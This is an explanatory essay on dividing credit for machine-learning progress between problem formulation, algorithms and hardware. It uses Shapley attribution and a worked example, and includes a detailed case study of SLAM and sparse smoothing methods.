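# Problem formulation and hardware as sources of progress in machine learning

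## Formulation, hardware and how to divide the credit

In machine learning, programs acquire skills by adjusting themselves to data. Their abilities have grown enormously since the 1980s, and they now recognise photographs, translate between languages, steer robots, write software and prove theorems. Some people credit ideas, meaning better mathematical statements of problems and better procedures for solving them, while others credit hardware, because chips became faster and companies bought far more of them. Those who credit ideas often cite simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robotics problem in which a robot builds a map of an unknown place while working out its own position in it.

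Forecasts of progress in machine learning depend on how much ideas and hardware each contributed in the past, and on whether the answer carries over from one field to another. If restating problems contributed most, a field can stall through a hardware boom and then advance quickly when somebody finds the right formulation. If computing power contributed most, progress should roughly follow budgets and slow down when they do. General intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do, may likewise need an idea that nobody has had yet, or only larger computers. The split may also have no fixed value, because a new method and a new machine often make each other more useful.

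### Six inputs

"Ideas" and "machinery" are loose words, and between them they cover at least five things: formulation, algorithm, implementation, hardware and spending on compute.

A formulation states a problem mathematically, specifying what is unknown, what is assumed, and what quantity to compute or optimise. An algorithm is a procedure for solving a formulated problem, and many algorithms can solve the same formulation. For example, "find the shortest tour through these cities" is a formulation. One algorithm for it tries every tour, and another abandons a tour as soon as it grows longer than the best so far. "Find a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest" is a different formulation, and it takes far less computation to solve when there are many cities.

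Loosening a problem in this way can bring more progress than working harder on the original. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey of exact algorithms for 113 problems, in which running times had improved dramatically for 14% and very little for around half. Approximate algorithms can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger, and since they solve a slightly different problem, part of the credit belongs to the people who changed the problem.

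"Formulation" has two senses. It can mean a mathematical model of a task, as when a roboticist writes down how a robot's position, the layout of a room and a sensor's errors relate to one another. It can also mean the choice of an objective or a benchmark. Recognising what is in a picture became a problem that thousands of people could work on once they agreed to count the errors a program made on a fixed set of labelled photographs. Such a benchmark defines what counts as better without containing any theory of vision. The difference matters for dividing credit because a good model makes a given score easier to reach, while a new objective changes what is scored.

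Implementation is the code that carries out an algorithm and the way that code uses the chip. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Leiserson (2018) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on one machine. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. The same loops in C took 1,156 seconds, and reordering them so that the processor fetched neighbouring numbers from memory together cut the time to 178 seconds. Better compiler settings, the use of all 18 processor cores and further tuning to the chip reduced it to 0.39 seconds. The final program was 53,292 times faster than the first, on the same hardware and with the same number of arithmetic operations, about 137 billion. Leiserson warns that gains of this size are unusual. Even so, anyone who compares a carefully coded new method with a carelessly coded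 old one may credit the new idea for a speedup that came from better code.

Hardware progress means more operations per second, or per dollar, from better chips. Moore's law, which began as a 1965 prediction by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for half a century, but Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller and that further speed gains will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design.

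Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on a task, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows when chips improve, but also when somebody buys more chips or runs them for longer, so progress credited to hardware can come from better chip engineering or from more spending. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable AI models have risen 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a budget grows more than a million-fold in ten years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 32 over the same period, leaving a factor of about 40,000 to come from specialised chips, longer runs and much larger purchases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

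Data is a sixth input, which many accounts count as part of algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by experiment. They took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. On a bundle of ten fairly easy tests, six years of better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and they think the newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make much larger runs possible, which a small experiment cannot detect. Still, the result makes it hard to read "algorithmic progress" as a measure of ingenuity, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term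 a bit of a misnomer for this reason.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements in chips and in training methods are measured in different units. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one. If the new method reaches a given performance with compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to reach the same performance, the gain is C′/C.

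Some cases need very little estimating. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. After learning to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, it outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, the model that Toolformer beat had taken only about 7 times as much, so the evidence there supports only a gain above 7-fold.

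The figure therefore depends on the test as much as on the method. InstructGPT is a clearer example because its developers changed the objective. After ordinary training, they trained the model further to produce answers that people preferred. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this change was equivalent to increasing compute more than 3,900-fold for following instructions and more than 130-fold for some other language tests, but brought no gain on many others. No single number describes how much better InstructGPT was, and they offer the compute-equivalent gain only as a rough guide to significance.

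The gain can also vary with the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). A single multiplier is enough only if f is constant. The gain seems to have varied with compute for the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models.

### Shares, logarithms and order

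Gains from different sources multiply, so the percentage of the time saved that is credited to each depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a job takes 1,000 seconds, a new method cuts the work tenfold, and a new machine runs a hundred times faster. With both, the job takes one second. If the method comes first, it saves 900 of the 999 seconds and appears to account for 90% of the gain. If it comes after the machine, it saves 9 seconds and appears to account for less than 1%. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn products into sums. The method contributes one factor of ten and the machine two, so the method's share is one third in either order.

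Dividing credit by multiplying separate gains works only when each change brings the same factor whatever else has changed, and often it does not. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to the training of small language models one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave a 7.9-fold gain. Some of the improvements must have had overlapping effects, so whichever one a historian adds last will look weaker than it did alone.

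The usual remedy is a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's earnings among its members. As *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains, each member's share is the amount by which the total rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one by one. The shares always add up to the total, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. For progress in computing, the members are the inputs. Two inputs can be ordered in 2 ways, three in 6, and the six inputs above in 720.

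The averaging requires knowing how every combination of inputs would have performed, including ones that were never tried, such as the old method on the new machine. That takes four measurements for two inputs and 64 for six. When some are missing, analysts often estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have brought and credit algorithms with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this residual with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital or labour. Crediting algorithms this way treats capability as the quality of the algorithms times compute. The paper argues that this model fits badly because algorithmic gains in AI so far have favoured large scales.

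### A worked example

Suppose method A solves a problem of size n in n³ operations. A new formulation of the problem permits method B, which needs 100n² operations. An old machine performs 10⁶ operations a second and a new one performs 10⁸.

One way to compare the pairings of method and machine is by the largest problem each can solve in one second. On the old machine, method A reaches n = 100, since 100³ is 10⁶, and method B also reaches 100. On the new machine, method A reaches about 464 and method B reaches 1,000. The new formulation alone therefore gives no increase in problem size, the new machine alone gives a factor of 4.6, and the two together give a factor of 10.

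The total to divide is 1, measured in powers of ten. The formulation adds 0 if it comes first, and if it comes second it adds the step from 464 to 1,000, which is one third. Averaging the two orders gives the formulation 1/6 and hardware 5/6. Equivalently, hardware alone accounts for two thirds, the formulation alone accounts for nothing, and the last third appears only when both are present. Shapley's rule splits that third equally between them. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show it to be right or wrong.

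Another way to measure progress is to fix the problem and time the solution. At n = 1,000, the job described earlier, method A on the old machine takes 1,000 seconds and method B on the new machine takes one second. At n = 100,000, method A takes about 32 years and method B about 2 hours 47 minutes.

| What one measures | Gain from new formulation alone | Gain from new machine alone | Gain from both | Formulation's share |
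|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest problem solved in one second | 1× | 4.6× | 10× | 1/6 |
| Time to solve n = 1,000 | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 1/3 |
| Time to solve n = 100,000 | 1,000× | 100× | 100,000× | 3/5 |

If we measure time, the formulation's share is 1 − 2/log₁₀ n. At n = 10 the share is −1, because method B is ten times slower than the method it replaced at that size. The share rises to zero at n = 100 and one half at n = 10,000, and approaches 1 as problems grow further.

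Even the compute-equivalent gain of B over A depends on which method's performance is the target. If both methods use 10⁸ operations, B could match A's result with 4.6 times less compute, but A would need 10 times more to match B's. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people often confuse these two comparisons, and that there is little experimental evidence on how much they differ for real AI systems.

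A share of credit is meaningful only for a stated metric, problem size and baseline. In practice, changing any of the three changes the estimate.

*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) reports that, for problems of size one million, 30% of algorithms had sped up faster than hardware. But nearly 80% of algorithm families had not improved how their memory use grows with problem size since their first algorithm appeared.

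Whether better algorithms or faster hardware contributed more to solving the Poisson equation in three dimensions, a standard equation of physics, depends on the size of the problem. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) compares the algorithmic gains with 24 doublings under Moore's law, a factor of about 16 million. The algorithms contribute more on any grid finer than 64 points a side, and their lead grows without limit as the grid is refined. In machine learning, the level of performance plays the role of problem size. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition could differ about tenfold, depending on whether the accuracy level was easy or hard. An easy level makes compute look more important, because old methods can reach it with a little more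 compute. Old methods may never reach a hard level, so algorithms seem to explain almost everything there.

The division of credit also depends on the baseline. If the worked example starts from a still older machine, one that performs 10⁴ operations a second, method B is at first the worse choice, handling n = 10 against 21.5 for method A. The new formulation then subtracts a third of a power of ten if it comes before the faster hardware and adds a third if it comes after, so its Shapley share of the total progress is exactly zero. Erdil and Besiroglu applied Shapley's rule to pairs of well-known image classifiers and put the share of algorithms at 71% for one pair and 25% for another. Gundlach and colleagues give a starker example from language models. They consider a series of "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each word, and suppose that compute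 rises every year. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers displaced, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Efficiency measured against an obsolete design can therefore keep growing for as long as budgets rise, without any improvement on the methods already in use.

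## SLAM: two problems become one estimation problem

SLAM has a clearer baseline than most cases of progress, because roboticists worked on it both as two separate problems and as one. A robot with an accurate map can find its position by comparing its sensor readings with the map. A robot that knows its position exactly can build a map by plotting each reading from there. Either task is fairly simple alone, as Montemerlo explains in *FastSLAM* (doctoral thesis, Carnegie Mellon University, 2003). In an abandoned mine or on the seabed, however, a robot has neither a map nor a known position, and it needs each to get the other.

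Wheel sensors give a rough estimate of the robot's path, but their errors accumulate. Montemerlo plots laser scans from an office building along the path that the wheel sensors reported, and the map becomes less accurate the further the robot drives. Laser noise affects each reading separately, whereas an error in the robot's position shifts every reading from that spot in the same direction.

### One probability for pose and map

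A robot's pose is its position and orientation at one moment. Let xₖ be the pose at step k and m the positions of all the landmarks, meaning the features of the surroundings whose positions the robot estimates. Let Uₖ be all the movement commands so far and Zₖ all the sensor readings. Mapping alone means computing the probability of m when the whole path is known, and localisation alone means computing the probability of xₖ when m is known. In the standard statement of SLAM, which Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006) set out in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, the quantity to compute is

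P(xₖ, m | Zₖ, Uₖ, x₀),

the joint probability of the current pose and the whole map, given the readings, the commands and the starting pose x₀. It covers every combination of pose and map, so a program need not settle the position before the map or the map before the position.

Two models describe the robot. The motion model, P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, uₖ), gives the probability of each new pose after the latest command uₖ. The observation model, P(zₖ | xₖ, m), gives the probability of the latest reading zₖ for a given pose and map. The program alternates between a predict step and an update step:

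- **Predict.** The program takes every pose that the robot might have had, spreads its probability over the poses that the command could have led to, and adds up the results. The pose becomes less certain, and the landmarks stay where they were.
- **Update.** The program multiplies the probability of each combination of pose and map by the probability of the actual reading under that combination. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' theorem, and it shifts probability towards the combinations that fit the reading.

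The scheme assumes that landmarks do not move, that the next pose depends only on the last pose and the command, and that readings are independent of one another given the pose and the map.

### Landmark errors move together

Roboticists had long either avoided spatial uncertainty by using precise machinery and fixed reference points or added up the worst possible error at every step, which gave very pessimistic bounds. Statistical methods were only beginning to enter the field when the IEEE Robotics and Automation Conference met in San Francisco in 1986. Durrant-Whyte, writing with Bailey, recalls that he, Peter Cheeseman, Jim Crowley and others filled paper tablecloths and napkins with discussions of consistent mapping.

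The landmark paper that followed, *Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics* (Smith, Self and Cheeseman, 2013), dates from 1986 and went online in 2013. It puts the robot's pose and the position of every object into one list of numbers and pairs that list with a covariance matrix. The diagonal of the matrix holds each number's variance, a measure of its uncertainty. The other entries, the covariances, measure how much the errors in two numbers vary together.

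In a simulated example, the robot senses object 1, moves, senses object 2, and then senses object 1 again. The last reading improves the estimates of the robot's position and of both objects, including object 2, which the robot did not sense again. To illustrate how, suppose a robot moves along a straight corridor, its sensor has a typical error of 10 cm, and the drive between its two stops adds an error of 1 m.

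1. From a known starting point, the robot senses door A. The error in A's position is 10 cm.
2. The robot drives on, and the error in its own position grows to 1 m.
3. It senses door B. The error in B's position is also about 1 m, nearly all of it inherited from the robot.
4. It senses door A again. Since A's position is good to 10 cm and the new reading adds another 10 cm, the error in the robot's position falls to about 14 cm.
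5. B lies at a measured distance from the robot, good to 10 cm, so the error in B's position falls to about 17 cm.

The correction reaches B through the covariance between B and the robot. A program that treated their errors as unrelated would leave B uncertain by 1 m. It would also underestimate the error in the robot's position. If the robot sensed B a second time from the same spot before returning to A, the program would cut its estimate of that error from 1 m to 71 cm, even though the second look gives no information about where the robot is in the corridor.

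### Researchers drop the correlations

The paper implied that a consistent solution needed one joint estimate of the pose and every landmark, which the program would have to revise after every observation. The computation grows with the square of the number of landmarks. Smith and colleagues did not examine how the errors behave over a long run, and researchers widely assumed that they would wander and grow without bound.

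If that were so, the computation would be hard to justify. According to Durrant-Whyte and Bailey, researchers therefore turned to approximations that treated the correlations between landmarks as small or forced them to zero, which left a separate small filter for each landmark. One of the two examples they cite is a 1992 book by Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard. For 1,000 landmarks on a flat floor, such an approximation stores about 4,000 numbers, a thousandth of what the full matrix holds. Theoretical work on the joint problem stopped for a time, and many researchers went back to studying mapping or localisation alone.

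A working implementation of the joint method existed about four years before the field learned that its errors converge. Montemerlo credits Moutarlier and Chatila with the first implemented system, and Leonard (2015), in the lecture *30 Years of SLAM*, dates the "first complete SLAM implementation" to 1991.

### The joint problem converges

Durrant-Whyte and Bailey describe the conceptual breakthrough as the realisation that the combined problem converges, and that it does so because of the correlations researchers had been trying to remove. Durrant-Whyte, Rye and Nebot announced the result and coined the name SLAM in a survey they presented at the 1995 International Symposium on Robotics Research. Csorba developed most of the theory in a 1996 paper and a 1997 Oxford thesis. Dissanayake and colleagues published a full proof in 2001.

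The proof shows that the determinant of the map's covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of uncertainty, never rises as observations come in and tends towards zero. The same holds for the part of the matrix that covers any two landmarks. The uncertainty of each individual landmark also falls, but only to a minimum set by the robot's initial uncertainty and the quality of its observations. The determinant can still tend towards zero because the remaining error is common to the whole map. The landmarks end up in the right places relative to one another, but the map as a whole may be slightly off relative to the outside world.

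Whenever the robot in the corridor senses both doors from one spot, subtracting one reading from the other gives the distance between the doors with an error of about 14 cm. The robot's own position cancels out, so a hundred such pairs with independent noise reduce the error to 1.4 cm even if the robot has only a vague estimate of where it is. The error in door A's position relative to the starting point stays just under 10 cm, because later readings add little information about where the robot began. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey compare the map to a network of springs that connect the landmarks and become stiffer with each observation.

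Outdoor tests agreed with the theory. Around 2000, Guivant, Nebot and Durrant Whyte drove a utility vehicle around the top level of a car park and checked its position with satellite positioning accurate to 1 cm (*Simultaneous Localization and Map Building Using Natural features in Outdoor Environments*). With reflective beacons at known positions, the vehicle located itself to about 6 cm. When it also had to map the beacons, starting from an uncertainty of 10 cm, its errors stayed consistent with the bounds the program calculated, and those bounds never fell below the initial uncertainty. On rougher ground, with tree trunks and other natural features as landmarks, the vehicle ran for more than 20 minutes. The uncertainty in the landmarks' positions fell steadily, ending below 20 cm for most of them.

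The proof covers only the linear Gaussian case, in which poses and readings are related linearly and all noise follows a bell curve. A real robot turns, so its position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the same year as the proof, Julier and Uhlmann published a counterexample to the theory. Five years later, Durrant-Whyte and Bailey described inconsistency in nonlinear problems as inevitable and sometimes dramatic, and listed a general proof as an open problem. They still considered SLAM solved "at a theoretical and conceptual level".

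### The extended Kalman filter and its cost

Computing the joint probability exactly is usually impossible. The extended Kalman filter (EKF), the standard method of the 1990s, approximates it with a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve fully described by its means and covariance matrix. The ordinary Kalman filter is exact for linear Gaussian problems. The EKF extends this method to nonlinear problems by replacing curved relations with their tangents at the current estimate.

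In the update step, the filter predicts the reading it should get, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and multiplies the difference by the gain matrix W to get a correction for every number in the state. The covariance matrix P then becomes P − WSWᵀ, where S is the covariance of the difference. Because the landmarks are all correlated, one sighting changes every entry of P.

On a flat floor, the state holds three numbers for the pose and two for each landmark, so N landmarks need a matrix with 2N + 3 rows and columns. That is about 4 million entries for 1,000 landmarks and 400 million for 10,000. The table assumes that the robot detects ten landmarks in each laser scan, that it takes five scans a second, as in Guivant and colleagues' tests, and that processing each sighting takes four operations per matrix entry.

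| Landmarks | Numbers in the state | Entries in the covariance matrix | FLOP per second for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 603 | 364,000 | 73 million |
| 1,000 | 2,003 | 4 million | 800 million |
| 10,000 | 20,003 | 400 million | 80 billion |

The predict step takes less computation if programmers exploit its structure. A naive version multiplies full matrices and takes on the order of N³ operations, but a movement changes only the pose and its covariances with the landmarks. The second part of Bailey and Durrant-Whyte's tutorial, *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (SLAM)* (2006), shows that the number of operations can therefore be linear in N. Guivant and colleagues' wheel and steering sensors produced readings ten times as often as their laser, so they also postponed part of this work until a laser scan arrived. By their formula, ten predictions with 200 landmarks take about 2,100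 operations instead of more than 18,000.

Another weakness of the EKF is that it cannot undo a wrong match between a reading and a landmark. Montemerlo notes that considering several readings together makes matching much more reliable, though it takes more computation. Even then, the filter commits to a single answer at every step, and repeated mistakes eventually make it diverge.

### What computers of the 1990s could run

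Guivant and colleagues named processor time, more than memory, as one of the main obstacles to SLAM. Their outdoor run used a little over 200 landmarks. Montemerlo reports that people rarely used the full EKF in practice and that it generally did not scale beyond a few hundred landmarks, although a reasonably large environment might contain millions of features. Thrun, Liu and colleagues give the same limit in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping With Sparse Extended Information Filters*. By 2006, more efficient variants of the EKF handled many thousands of landmarks in real time, and the methods in the next section avoid the quadratic cost altogether.

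Because the full filter's computation grew with the square of the number of landmarks, faster chips also helped less. If computer speed had doubled every two years between 1986 and 2001, it would have risen about 180-fold, but the number of landmarks the filter could handle would have risen only 13-fold. A machine that handled 300 landmarks in 2001 would correspond to one that handled about 22 in 1986. Researchers in the late 1980s could run the joint formulation only on very small maps, so the computation required by the full matrix was a practical as well as a theoretical reason to drop the correlations.

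The convergence result did not depend on faster computers. It follows algebraically from a formulation that Smith and colleagues had already written down, and someone could have derived it by hand in 1986. The 1995 breakthrough is therefore better described as a theorem about an existing formulation than as a new formulation. Researchers learned from it that the heavy computation was worth doing.

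Lack of compute probably delayed that theorem, though the evidence is thin. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey say researchers turned to approximations both because of the computational cost and because they did not understand the convergence behavior. With more compute, more groups might have run the full filter on large simulated maps and noticed that the errors fell. Moutarlier and Chatila did run the full filter early, but their system did not overturn the general assumption. The main account of the episode also comes from a participant. Durrant-Whyte attended the 1986 conference, wrote one of the approximations, and co-wrote the 1995 survey.

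As in the worked example, the credit due to the joint formulation depends on the metric. It greatly improved accuracy because it keeps the information that lets one reading correct the rest of the map, which separate filters discard. But it reduced the number of landmarks that a given computer can handle, since for a map of 1,000 landmarks it stores a thousand times as many numbers as separate filters do.

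Faster hardware would eventually have made the original method practical for much larger maps. The tuned matrix program in Leiserson's lecture ran at about 350 billion operations a second, more than four times what the table requires for 10,000 landmarks. That comparison leaves out the time to move a matrix of about 3 gigabytes in and out of memory. Even at that speed, a map with a million landmarks would be far too large, because its covariance matrix would have 4 trillion entries.

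## SLAM as sparse least squares

Roboticists avoided the extended Kalman filter's quadratic running time by estimating every pose the robot had occupied instead of only the latest. This gave them more equations, but almost all the coefficients were zeros, which a program could skip. They call the approach smoothing because later readings also correct the estimates of earlier poses. In *Square Root SAM* (SAM stands for smoothing and mapping), Dellaert and Kaess derived the method step by step and timed it against the filter.

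### From a probability to a sum of squares

Let X stand for all the poses x₀ to x_M, L for all the landmarks, and Z for all the landmark readings. Under the same assumptions as the filter, their joint probability is a product:

P(X, L, Z) = P(x₀) · ∏ P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) · ∏ P(zₖ | x, l).

The formula has one factor for each movement uᵢ and one for each reading zₖ, where x and l are the pose and the landmark that the reading involves. A factor graph is a drawing of this formula, with a node for each unknown and each factor, and lines from each factor to its unknowns. A movement factor connects two consecutive poses, and a reading factor connects one pose to one landmark, so no factor involves more than two unknowns, however large the map becomes.

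Getting from the graph to a map takes four steps:

1. Take logarithms. If the noise is Gaussian, each factor is proportional to exp(−½(e/σ)²), where e is the gap between the actual and the predicted reading and σ is the sensor's typical error. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable path and map are the ones that minimise the sum of all the (e/σ)². This is a least-squares problem.
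2. Linearise. The predicted readings depend on sines and cosines of the robot's heading. The program starts from a guess and replaces each curve with its tangent there. The unknown is now δ, the list of corrections to the guess, and the sum becomes ‖Aδ − b‖². Each row of the matrix A belongs to one measured number and holds its sensitivity to each unknown, divided by σ. The list b holds the errors at the guess, also divided by σ.
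3. Factorise. The best δ satisfies AᵀAδ = Aᵀb. Cholesky factorisation rewrites AᵀA as RᵀR, where R has only zeros below its diagonal. Two rounds of substitution then give δ, one unknown at a time.
4. Add δ to the guess and return to step 2 until the corrections become negligible.

The repetition in step 4 also improves accuracy. The extended Kalman filter computes each tangent once and blends the result into its covariance matrix, so errors from a poor estimate remain. A smoothing program keeps the original readings, so it can recompute the tangents at a better estimate.

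### Why extra unknowns reduce the work

Consider again the robot in the corridor, with a sensor error of 10 cm and a driving error of 1 m. From position 0 it measures door A at 5.0 m. Its wheels then report a drive of 3.0 m. At the new spot it measures door B 4.0 m ahead and door A 1.2 m ahead. If x is the new position and p and q are the positions of doors A and B, the program minimises

((p − 5)/0.1)² + ((x − 3)/1)² + ((q − x − 4)/0.1)² + ((p − x − 1.2)/0.1)².

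The wheels and the two readings of door A disagree by 0.8 m. Because the wheels are much less accurate, the solution puts the robot at 3.78 m, door A at 4.99 m and door B at 7.78 m. The matrix AᵀA, which engineers call the information matrix, is:

| | x | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 201 | −100 | −100 |
| **p** | −100 | 200 | 0 |
| **q** | −100 | 0 | 100 |

That entry is zero because no reading involves both doors, so their estimated positions affect each other only through x. The covariance matrix is the inverse of this matrix and has no zeros. For instance, the covariance between the two doors is about 98 cm².

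When the robot drives on, a filter drops x. To keep the information that x carried, the filter has to link the doors directly, so the zero becomes −49.8. Dropping a pose from which the robot saw 100 landmarks links all 4,950 pairs of them. Eventually every landmark is linked to every other, and the filter's matrix is full whether it stores covariances or their inverse. A smoothing program never drops x, so the zero stays.

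Dellaert and Kaess illustrate this with a simulated robot that takes 422 readings of 24 landmarks from 95 poses. Each pose is three numbers and each landmark is two, for a total of 333 unknowns. The matrix A has 1,126 rows, with three for each of the 94 movements between poses and two (direction and distance) for each reading. With m rows and n unknowns, a program that ignores the zeros in A needs (m + n/3)n² operations, or about 137 million here. Forming AᵀA takes 125 million of these, and factorising it takes 12 million.

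But each row from a landmark reading involves only five of the 333 unknowns, and each row from a movement at most six, so more than 98% of A is zeros. Skipping them cuts the work of forming AᵀA from 125 million operations to about 37,000. The saving in the factorisation depends on the order in which the program deals with the unknowns.

### Which unknown to eliminate first

Factorising a matrix amounts to eliminating unknowns one by one, as in school algebra, by expressing each in terms of the others and substituting. Each elimination links all the unknowns that were connected to the eliminated one, and any new links appear in the matrix as new non-zero entries, called fill-in. In the corridor, eliminating x first links the two doors, while eliminating the doors first creates no new links because each door is connected only to x.

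Eliminating landmarks first is not always best, because eliminating a landmark that the robot saw from 100 poses links all 100 poses to each other. Finding the best order is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Programs therefore use rules of thumb such as colamd, which picks an order intended to keep fill-in low.

Dellaert and Kaess measured the effect in a simulated street grid with 500 landmarks, where the robot took 1,000 steps.

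| What the program stores | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|
| The filter's covariance matrix | 500,000 |
| R, with all poses first and then all landmarks | 2.8 million |
| R, with colamd's ordering | 250,000 |
| R, with colamd applied to whole poses and landmarks | 130,000 |

With a bad ordering, smoothing needs more than five times as much storage as the filter. The new formulation therefore improved on the filter only when combined with an ordering algorithm that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. Colamd works only from a grid of numbers, but a roboticist knows that the three numbers of a pose belong together. Treating them as one unknown roughly halved the number of entries in R (last row of the table) and made the factorisation 15 times faster on data from a real robot.

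Dellaert and Kaess ran their simulations in MATLAB on a workstation with a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor. In one simulation, the robot discovered more and more landmarks over 500 steps, and the program recomputed the whole path and map at every step. Smoothing became faster than the extended Kalman filter once the map reached about 600 landmarks. At 1,100 landmarks, the factorisation used for smoothing took about 0.6 seconds, while a filter update took more than a second. The gain was less than twofold, but it grows with the map because the filter's time rose quadratically and the smoother's almost linearly. Dellaert and Kaess compared smoothing with the standard filter and left a comparison with the faster filters of the time to later work.

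They also tested a robot with eight cameras that drove about 190 m through an office building. The final problem had 14,709 unknowns and 36,337 rows. On a laptop with a 2 GHz Pentium M, forming AᵀA took about 0.6 seconds and factorising it took 0.1 seconds. A dense solution would have needed about 9 trillion operations, which would have taken the laptop 37 minutes even at a generous two operations per clock cycle.

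Smoothing also has drawbacks. The problem grows with the robot's path, even if the robot stays in one room, whereas a filter's matrix grows only with the map. Computing the uncertainties takes extra work because the program no longer stores the covariances. And if the robot can see every landmark from every position, no ordering avoids heavy fill-in. That case is rare because walls and limited range keep most landmarks out of sight.

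### Updating the answer as the robot moves

The first version of Square Root SAM factorised the matrix from scratch each time, although a new reading usually concerns only recent poses and nearby landmarks. *iSAM* (Kaess, Ranganathan and Dellaert, 2008) updates R instead. It adds the new reading as a row beneath R, then clears that row with Givens rotations, which combine two rows to make a chosen entry zero. While a simulated robot explored new ground, the number of rotations per step did not grow with path length.

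When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the new readings link its latest pose to old landmarks, which adds nonzero entries to R. To keep R sparse, the program reorders the unknowns and refactorises everything at intervals, typically every 100 steps. On a simulated figure-of-eight path that the robot drove twice, combining updates with periodic refactorisation was between 10 and 1,000 times faster than either updating alone or refactorising at every step, apart from brief peaks in computing time when the program reordered.

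The test on real data used a recording from Victoria Park in Sydney, where a vehicle with a laser scanner drove 4 km among trees in 26 minutes. iSAM processed the recording in 7.7 minutes on a 2 GHz Pentium M laptop, including the time to decide which tree each reading belonged to and to solve for the full path and map after every step. The final matrix R had 21,187 columns, with an average of fewer than ten non-zero entries per column.

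Its successor, *iSAM2*, by Kaess, Johannsson and colleagues, removed the periodic pauses. It arranges the contents of R as a tree. A new reading affects only the part of the tree between the unknowns it involves and the root, so the program rebuilds that part and reattaches the untouched branches. It also takes new tangents only for unknowns whose estimates have moved by more than a threshold. Kaess and colleagues ran the programs on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz Intel i7-720 processor. SPA, in the fourth column, solves the whole sparse problem again at every step.

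| Test | Poses | Measurements | SPA | iSAM | iSAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (real laser data) | 910 | 4,453 | 4.4 s | 5.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Manhattan (simulated) | 3,500 | 5,598 | 41 s | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |
| W10000 (simulated) | 10,000 | 64,311 | 1,081 s | 357 s | 224 s |
| City20000 (simulated) | 20,000 | 26,770 | 977 s | 141 s | 323 s |

The newer method is faster than iSAM when there are many measurements per pose, because iSAM's matrix fills in between reorderings, but it is slower when there are few. On W10000, another program, HOG-Man, was faster than both, taking 164 seconds.

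The 2008 paper also includes the Manhattan test, which took iSAM 140.9 seconds on the Pentium M. A few years later, iSAM ran the test 22 times faster on a newer laptop with a lower clock speed. Some of the gain came from the processor and some from the code, since the 2008 program was written in OCaml and the later test used a separate open-source release. The two papers don't contain enough information to separate these effects. On the newer laptop, iSAM was 6.5 times faster than SPA on this test.

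### Filters and processing power

A camera takes dozens of images a second, too many for even a sparse solver to handle, so designers of real-time systems reduced the problem in two ways. A filter uses every image but drops the old pose each time, which links all the points in the map to one another. A keyframe system keeps a few images, discards the rest along with their measurements, and solves the least-squares problem for those it kept. Computer vision researchers call this problem bundle adjustment.

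In 2010 Strasdat, Montiel and Davison, in *Real-time Monocular SLAM*, compared the two approaches for a single camera. They simulated a camera that moved one metre sideways in front of a flat scene three metres away, then repeated the experiment with an almost pure rotation and with a forward motion along a corridor. They varied the number of images from 1 to 16 and the number of points from 12 to 425, and calculated how precisely the measurements determined the camera's final pose. They assumed that the filter would be as accurate as bundle adjustment, which favoured the filter. To compare computing time, they timed a standard bundle adjustment library and the update step of Davison's published filter.

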